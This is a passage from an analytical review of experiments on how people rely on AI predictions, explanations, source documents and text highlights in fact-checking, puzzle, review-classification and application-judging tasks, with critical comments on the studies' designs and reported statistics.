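The printed correlation between trust and use of the AI's predictions is unreliable. The paper reports a positive correlation of 0.425 for the three groups combined, but a negative one within each group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups had similar average trust and used the predictions at similar rates, so pooling them could hardly have turned three negative correlations into a positive one. A simple sign error wouldn't fully explain the discrepancy either, because correlations of 0.35 or less in such similar groups should not combine to 0.425. The published version repeats all of these figures and renames the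 trust score "subjective reliance".

The two weaker correlations do not have this problem, and they fit the participants' comments. But they do not show the direction of causation, because participants rated their trust only after all eight claims, and finding errors in the documents may have lowered it.

### A free alternative and unnamed sources

Participants who chose "Do more research" did not have to do any. They received the same £4.50 and went on to the next claim. A fact-checker who makes this choice has to spend time on the research, so she would probably accept more of the AI's verdicts, right and wrong. The experiment may therefore understate how much fact-checkers over-rely on AI in their work.

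It also doesn't show whether people who declined a wrong verdict knew it was wrong. Someone who had read that only some tea bags contain plastic could be certain the claim was false, but had to choose "Do more research", the same option as someone who was unsure. People were asked in a follow-up question whether the AI was incorrect or more information was needed, but the published results don't include their answers.

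Caution wastes more effort when errors are rarer than in the experiment. Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 claims and people behave as these participants did. They would decline about 24 of the right verdicts and 6 of the wrong ones, and release the other 4 errors. An organisation would then investigate about four right verdicts for each error it caught. This extra work may be acceptable for a fact-checker whose reputation depends on accuracy, but it would use up much of the time the AI saved.

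The researchers removed the names of the documents' sources so that participants' opinions of a newspaper or website would not affect the results. They told participants to assume that all the documents were reasonably reliable. Participants still wanted to know the sources, and some tried to guess a source's quality from the document's language and format, and most often from whether it contained statistics. These guesses could be wrong, because a document with many statistics may come from someone selling a product. Both documents about tea bags promoted brands of plastic-free tea, which a careful reader could tell from the text alone.

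The documents were also unusually easy to use. They were short extracts, and for at least four claims one of them included a fact-checker's conclusion. A document about the hotel stated that "the claim is fabricated", and one about Lagan Valley stated that it was "fair to say" the area was one of the least wooded. Professional fact-checkers often work on claims nobody has checked yet, so they have no such conclusion to consult. They would have to combine several longer documents, and a misleading selection of quotations would be harder to notice. Even with these documents available, participants used more than a third of the wrong predictions.

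Other features of the experiment encouraged checking. The instructions and a practice example showed participants how to open the documents, and the list of boxes reminded them of the evidence after every claim. The researchers also excluded 22 people who had failed more than one attention or memory check. An ordinary user in a hurry would probably open fewer documents.

Every group had the source documents. Warren and colleagues suggest that this access may explain why the explanations in their study did not increase overreliance, although explanations had done so in some earlier studies. This is plausible, and Sun adds that the documents may have made up for weaknesses in both kinds of explanation. Testing this would require comparing participants who have the documents with participants who don't.

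### Passages or explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues made this comparison in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), with 80 online workers split into five groups of 16. Each worker judged whether 20 claims were true or false, with no time limit. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had used Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool other people. Half of the claims were true.

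One group saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search system found in Wikipedia, which averaged 188 words each. A third saw an explanation by ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version), which was given the same paragraphs and asked whether the claim was true. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly with the paragraphs and 59.5% without them, the latter being about the same as people without help.

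| Accuracy | Claim alone | Ten paragraphs | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Claims ChatGPT got right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Claims ChatGPT got wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

People were about as accurate with ChatGPT's explanations as with the source paragraphs, and they took 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations were much less accurate than people given neither. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed anything wrong.

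Many participants said that the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the retrieved paragraphs, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. This is a reason to doubt Warren and colleagues' suggestion that explanations focused on evidence make mistakes easier to spot. Quotations may reassure readers who don't look them up, even if they help those who do.

People who read the paragraphs also did poorly on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. They were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. These claims were harder to begin with, and for 18.5% of all claims, the paragraphs lacked at least one necessary sentence. ChatGPT had worked from the same paragraphs, so a gap that misled it would often have made the claim hard for the reader to judge as well.

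Whether explanations or paragraphs are better depends on how often the model is right. Compared with paragraphs, explanations raised accuracy by 8 percentage points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. If *a* is the share of explanations that are right, the average change is 8*a* − 19(1 − *a*), which is zero when *a* is about 70%. Above that, explanations make decisions more accurate on average, as well as faster. Many later models would be right more often than this on such claims, but their remaining errors may also be more convincing, in which case the loss would exceed 19 points. People with explanations were also slightly less accurate than the 78% they would have reached by accepting all of ChatGPT's answers.

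ChatGPT's explanations included its verdict, while the paragraphs came without one, so some of the overreliance may have come from seeing a verdict rather than from the reasons given for it. No group saw the verdict without reasons, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, which did include such a group, adding reasons to a verdict made no detectable difference.

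The fourth group saw the paragraphs and the explanation together. They relied on wrong explanations significantly less than people who saw only the explanations, which supports the idea that documents protect readers from misleading explanations. This is better evidence than a comparison between experiments because Si and colleagues compared groups within one experiment. However, people who saw both were no more accurate than people who saw only the paragraphs.

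The fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. This also reduced overreliance, but people were no more accurate with it than with the paragraphs. The weaker argument sometimes contained an obvious error. One true claim stated that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by saying that Neptune has 14 known moons and that this contradicted the claim. A reader can reject that argument without opening Wikipedia, but a model forced to argue for the wrong answer may not always make such an obvious mistake.

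Each group had 16 people, so these percentages are less precise than they look, especially for the roughly one in five claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

### Links that few people open

Chatbots and AI search tools often show sources as links, so users have to leave the answer to read them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people answering questions with a language model relied less on its wrong answers and more appropriately on its right ones when the answers included such sources.

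Yet, as Warren and colleagues point out, people clicked on one or more of these sources only 22–28% of the time. In an earlier experiment on health questions by some of the same researchers, the rate was about 7%. Warren and colleagues' participants opened documents far more often, probably because one click revealed a short text on the same screen. The explanations also referred to the documents by number, but this can't be the main reason, since the control group had no such references and opened the most documents.

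The links helped even though few people read the sources. Warren and colleagues suspect that people reacted to the names of the sources, which the researchers had checked for quality. The presence of sources may also have made people think more carefully about the answer. In either case, people would have been responding partly to a sign that evidence existed, much as some participants in the fact-checking experiment treated statistics as a sign of quality.

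Kim and colleagues warn that worthless sources or broken links would presumably not help users. Language models also sometimes invent references, and a reader who never opens the links can't tell these from real ones.

Kim and colleagues also found that inconsistencies in an explanation can help people recognize an unreliable answer. Noticing them takes less effort than following a link, because both contradictory statements are already on the screen. But they appear only when the model contradicts itself. The explanation of the verdict on the tea-bag claim was consistent throughout, and the sentence that refuted it was in the document.

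## When highlights can improve a decision: theory and pooled results

A highlight can help a reader find a relevant passage and judge whether the AI's advice is right. It may lead her to the passage but do little to help her judge the advice, as when highlights in the contract experiments marked a relevant clause beside a wrong verdict.

### Directing readers to a passage

To see how highlights affect the search alone, researchers have to leave out the AI's verdict. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) did this with three sorting tasks. In two of them, online workers read summaries of scientific papers and decided whether the study involved people over 60, or whether it involved technology for online social contact. In the third, other workers decided whether an Amazon review was about a book.

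The highlights came from earlier workers, who had marked the passages they based their answers on. Two of the researchers judged which of these passages would help someone decide. In the main experiment, 1,337 workers saw either no highlights or highlights that were useful on none, a third, two thirds or all of the texts. Another group saw all the earlier workers' highlights combined.

Useful highlights did not detectably improve workers' accuracy on any of the three tasks, but they saved time on two. On the Amazon reviews, the median decision took 9.5 seconds when every highlight was useful and 15.6 seconds without highlights. A second experiment used long summaries, 83% of which had useful highlights. In one version, the median time fell by 44%, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, and median accuracy stayed at 67%.

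The true time saving may be less than 44%. Only 23% of the workers assigned to the version without highlights took on the job, compared with 41% of those assigned to highlights. The researchers suspect that the workers who accepted the job without highlights were more committed, and committed workers may also read more slowly. The difference in acceptance suggests that highlights make tedious work look more bearable, which matters if people can refuse it.

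Poor highlights reduced accuracy in some conditions. On the Amazon reviews, workers whose highlights were useful on only a third of the texts did significantly worse than every other group, including the one without highlights. Workers who saw only poor highlights did better, perhaps because they learned to ignore them. On the social-technology task, this group was the fastest, at 18.5 seconds against 32.5 without highlights. Ignoring the highlights doesn't obviously explain such a large difference, so highlights may save time partly because workers read less, not because they find the right passage sooner.

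A third experiment used highlights from three language models of the time, which were useful on 18% to 62% of texts, depending on the model and the task. None improved accuracy. One model, trained to answer questions by picking out a passage, picked one even when the text contained no evidence. The contract highlights had the same weakness when a contract did not mention the claim. Newer models would probably choose better passages, but the results with useful human highlights suggest that better passages would mainly save time.

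### Showing whether the advice is right

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much a user can learn about the advice from the look of a highlight. In its odds form,

odds that the AI is right, after seeing the highlight = odds before × (share of right answers with such a highlight ÷ share of wrong answers with such a highlight)

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 80 to 20, or 4. If sensible-looking highlights appear in 90% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, seeing them multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06. The odds rise to 4.24, a probability of 81%. If they appear in only 30% of wrong answers, seeing them multiplies the odds by 3, raising the odds to 12 and the probability to 92%.

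The same formula gives the probability after an odd-looking highlight. The last row of this table assumes there are only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer.

| | Sensible in 85% of wrong answers | Sensible in 30% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, given a sensible highlight | 81% | 92% |
| AI right, given an odd highlight | 73% | 36% |
| Accuracy if the user accepts everything | 80% | 80% |
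| Accuracy if she rejects advice with odd highlights | 75% | 86% |

In the left-hand column, the AI is still probably right when the highlight looks odd, so the user should accept its advice either way. She loses 5 points if she treats odd highlights as warnings. Highlights can improve her decisions only if some of them should change her mind, which, with these figures, requires that fewer than 60% of wrong answers have sensible-looking highlights.

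This creates a problem for designers who try to please users. People gave higher ratings to highlights that marked the words they expected. But if a designer makes every highlight look sensible, including those beside wrong answers, the two shares become equal and users can't tell from the highlights whether the advice is right. The shares also depend on the user. If the collarbone is highlighted for a diagnosis of pneumonia, a radiologist may find it odd, while a patient may see nothing wrong.

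### Answers that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They illustrate this with two highlighted texts. In one, the AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a biography that says so. If the biography is reliable, that sentence is enough to verify the answer. In the other, the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, and the reader can find that out only by reading the rest.

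On this view, the faithfulness of an explanation hardly matters for a single decision. A justification unrelated to how the model reached its answer will still help if the reader can check it. She can't tell whether the review is positive from a list of the words that moved the model towards "positive", even if the list is perfectly faithful.

Fok and Weld also show that people can benefit from a very weak AI if they can check its answers. Suppose a person who classifies 80% of images correctly on her own gets help from an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the explanations let her recognise every right answer, she can accept those and classify the remaining images herself. Her accuracy becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, which is higher than hers or the AI's alone.

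Some explanations let people check only one kind of answer. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws one, anyone can check whether the route crosses a wall. But a faulty route doesn't prove that there is no way out. Similarly, a highlighted clause may prove that a contract supports a claim, but highlighting can't prove that the contract never mentions the claim.

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and judge whether each explanation made the answer checkable.

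| Explanation makes the answer checkable | Results | Person and AI together beat either alone |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | In 3, but some or all of the credit may belong to the AI's prediction and confidence |
| Yes | 5 | In all 5 |

Five of the 24 results in the first row concern text highlights, including those from the experiments on fake hotel reviews and on beer and book reviews. The five successes include the results from the quiz game and from the spoken answers with evidence from Wikipedia.

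The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and it is easy to call an explanation checkable once it has worked. The quiz game is a debatable case. The highlighted words that helped its enthusiasts most seem to have reminded experts of things they knew, but did not prove any answer. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating checkability as a matter of degree that depends partly on the user's knowledge, which makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute. A stronger test would have independent judges rate how checkable an explanation is before anyone measures its effect.

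### The cost of checking

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. A simple version of the idea is that checking pays when

reward × (chance of being right after checking − chance of being right by accepting) > cost of checking

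If a right answer earns 10 cents and checking raises the chance of being right from 80% to 95%, checking is worth up to 1.5 cents of effort. An explanation reduces overreliance if it brings the effort of checking below that limit. It doesn't if checking the explanation is as much work as answering the question unaided, which Vasconcelos and colleagues think was the case in many earlier experiments. For instance, to use a list of a meal's ingredients, a person has to estimate each ingredient's contribution, which is about as hard as judging the whole meal.

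They tested the account in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers changed one part of the calculation at a time:

- **Harder mazes.** In easy mazes, people relied on wrong advice equally often with and without explanations. As the mazes became harder, explanations reduced overreliance.
- **Easier explanations.** In two experiments, overreliance fell further when the explanations took less effort to understand.
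- **Larger rewards.** People relied on wrong advice less when a right answer earned more money.
- **The value of an explanation.** In the last experiment, the researchers measured how much explanations were worth to people in money. People valued them more when the explanations were easy to understand and when the task was hard.

These experiments show that overreliance can change. They also suggest why highlights did so little to improve contract readers' decisions. Highlights made the clause easier to find, but interpreting it may have been the harder part.

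Making a check easier helps only if that check can show whether the answer is right. Highlighted Chain of Thought made it easier to check the copied numbers, but not the calculation. In a maze, following the line checks the whole answer. A maze also requires no expertise and has one certain answer, so the maze results probably show explanations under unusually good conditions.

### Choosing what to highlight

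In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) work out mathematically which facts an algorithm should highlight for a person who has time for only a few, and they test their answer on simulated readers. Most researchers instead start with a highlighting method and test what people do with it.

In their model, each case has many features, such as the size, age and heating system of a house. The algorithm sees all of them and reveals at most *k*. The person sees only those, fills in the rest from what she knows about houses in general, and decides. The algorithm shares her goals but gives no recommendation. In the main model, she knows how common each feature is and which features tend to occur together. This setup is closer to a contract with every unhighlighted section hidden than to one where the reader can still see the full text.

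The results depend on how the reader interprets the selection. A *naive* reader takes the highlighted facts at face value and infers nothing from their selection. A *sophisticated* reader knows the selection rule and learns from it too. Suppose a roof and a boiler are each equally likely to be good or bad, and the algorithm can report on only one. It reports on the roof if both are in the same condition, and on the boiler if they differ. When the algorithm reports that the roof is bad, a sophisticated reader knows that the boiler is bad too, while a naive reader learns only about the roof.

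Such rules are risky if readers might be naive. In another of the paper's examples, one feature can be 0 or 1 and the other 0 or a large odd number *B*, with all combinations equally likely. The best rule for sophisticated readers lets them work out both values exactly, but it highlights the trivial feature half the time. A naive reader then has to guess the important one. If *B* is 9, her average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always reveals the important feature. The gap grows without limit as *B* grows.

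The best rule for sophisticated readers can also be hard to compute. Guo and Spiess prove that finding it is NP-hard even when the algorithm may highlight only one feature, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. For naive readers, a computer can feasibly try every possible selection when *k* is small. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers. In their model, sophisticated readers do at least as well with the resulting highlights.

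For independent yes-or-no features, the best rule for naive readers is simple. If *p* is how often a feature occurs and *x* is 1 when this case has it and 0 otherwise, the algorithm highlights the features with the largest

(*x* − *p*)²

Suppose half of all houses have a garage and 2% have a cracked foundation. If an algorithm must always report the same feature, it should choose the garage, because that varies more from house to house. If it can choose a feature for each house, it should report the most surprising one, meaning the one furthest from its average. It should therefore report a crack whenever there is one, because the squared difference from the average is (1 − 0.02)², or about 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the garage. For houses without a crack, it should report whether there is a garage.

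The gain can be substantial. Suppose there are many independent features, each occurring in 30% of cases, and the algorithm reveals a fifth of them. By the paper's formulas, the average squared error per feature is 0.168 if the algorithm always reveals the same ones. If it reveals surprises, the error is 0.112 for naive readers and 0.070 for sophisticated readers, who realise that a feature the algorithm did not reveal is probably absent.

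Adding a highlight can make a reader's estimates less accurate, even when the highlighted fact is true. Suppose a house has a bad roof, a bad boiler or neither, but never both, and these three possibilities are equally likely. If the house has neither fault, a naive reader who learns that the roof is sound will raise her estimate of the chance of a boiler fault from one in three to one in two. Her total squared error then rises slightly, from 2/9 to 1/4.

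Guo and Spiess tested their rules on survey data for 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, with 44 features each. Rules that chose features separately for each home did much better than fixed lists. One such rule, which revealed up to ten features, cut the error by more than half and did better than revealing all 43 features other than the price.

That last result was possible because the algorithm already had each home's market value. It needed that value to choose the features that brought the simulated reader closest to the truth about the home, including what it was worth. An AI adviser that is wrong about a case would choose facts that lead a reader towards the same mistake. According to the paper, highlighted facts are correct by construction, unlike an AI-written summary. But a selection of correct facts can still mislead, as the quotations about tea bags did in the fact-checking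 experiment. The model is most useful as an argument for highlighting what is unusual about a case, which researchers have yet to test with people who can also read the rest of the text.

### Pooled results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), whose work Guo and Spiess cite, statistically combined the results of 106 studies in a meta-analysis. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone.

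People can gain from AI advice and still do worse than the AI alone, so this average doesn't mean that the advice made their decisions worse. It is weak evidence on whether highlights help when a person will make the decision regardless.

An average over many tasks can also hide the conditions under which advice works. If Fok and Weld are right, a collection dominated by predictions about crime, income and prices will show little benefit from explanations, because nobody can check such predictions at the time. A collection of mazes and factual questions would show a much larger benefit. An office could not use either average to predict how much a contract checker would help.

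### Separating the explanation from the prediction

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 students solve visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heat map or a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025.

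| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy, but their confidence rose only when they also saw the explanation, which did not make them any more accurate. A user could easily have credited the explanation with an improvement that came from the AI's answer. However, some of the small rise in confidence may have come from thinking about the puzzle again, since nobody answered a third time without an explanation.

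In a second experiment with similar puzzles, 100 students worked in five groups, and the AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding heat maps, written explanations or probabilities for each option to the AI's prediction made no detectable difference. Students found the probabilities clearest, and the group that saw them had the highest accuracy, though its lead could easily be due to chance. Written explanations scored almost as high for understanding (4.10 against 4.21 out of 5), but students who read them corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. This gap narrowly missed statistical significance.

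A third experiment, on logic questions from the American law school admission test, had a very different result. Eighty students worked in four groups, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. ChatGPT-5, a 2025 system, produced the predictions and one set of explanations, and experts wrote the other set.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Trust, 1 to 5 |
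|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | not reported |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 4.00 |
| With expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.80 |
| With ChatGPT-5 explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.45 |

Here, the explanation that students rated highest also led to the best decisions. With it, they followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so it did not just make them agree with the AI. The checking theory predicts this if readers can test each step of a clear argument in words but have to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but note that the two tasks also differed in the models, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities.

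The size of the gain also needs confirming. Each group had only 20 students, who all answered the same ten questions. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, and one of them is probably a copying mistake. Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations scored higher than the AI's 60%, but no group worked without AI, so it is unclear how well they would have done alone.

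*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared showing highlights with showing the prediction alone. Forty-seven trained tutors and 48 online workers judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort rather than talent. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, gave verdicts that were right 80% of the time. It also wrote its reasons and highlighted the parts of the praise it identified as meeting the standard. Each participant used all five of the study's displays.

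| | No AI | Verdict | Verdict and highlights | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tutors | 69.6% | 70.3% | 70.7% | 72.6% |
| Accuracy, online workers | 71.4% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 74.8% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong, tutors | 51.6% | 66.0% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong, online workers | 53.6% | 75.5% | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Seconds per decision, tutors | 6.7 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
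| Seconds per decision, online workers | 7.2 | 6.9 | 12.6 | 11.9 |

(The fifth display combined highlights and reasons, and its results were similar.)

Highlights had no detectable effect on accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, but decisions took almost twice as long. Written reasons made people follow more of the AI's verdicts, both right and wrong, so accuracy did not detectably change either. Ramírez and colleagues, in contrast, found that highlights saved time. Highlights probably slowed people down here because they needed only about seven seconds to judge a piece of praise without help, so the colours gave them more to look at without saving any search time.

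The online workers did better than the tutors overall because they followed the AI more, and the AI was more accurate than either group. This matches the gain on fake hotel reviews. If the AI had been right only half the time, the tutors' scepticism would probably have served them better.

Loan and job applications raise a further difficulty, because nobody can check when deciding whether an applicant will turn out well. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people judged such applications. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw how much each item in the application counted towards the prediction, which is the equivalent of highlighting for data in a table. Others saw general rules about the model.

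When the AI was right, the odds of a correct decision were about 1.5 times as high with the item-by-item explanation as with general rules. They were about 2.8 times as high when the AI's confidence was high as when it was low, so the confidence number again had more influence than the explanation. Neither result shows that people were better at judging the advice, because anything that increases agreement with the AI will raise accuracy on cases where the AI is right.

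When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, item-by-item explanations seemed to reduce overreliance among people who enjoyed effortful thinking less and increase it among those who enjoyed it more. Cau and Spano suggest that the second group may have thought harder about the explanation and convinced themselves that the AI's answer was right. The finding rests on only 133 decisions and a borderline result (p = .041). The overreliance rates in the paper's text, between 11% and 28%, are also far below the 62% to 81% that its regression table implies for job applications, so at most the direction of the effect is usable. Everyone saw some kind of explanation, so the analysis can't test whether either kind was better than the prediction and confidence score alone.
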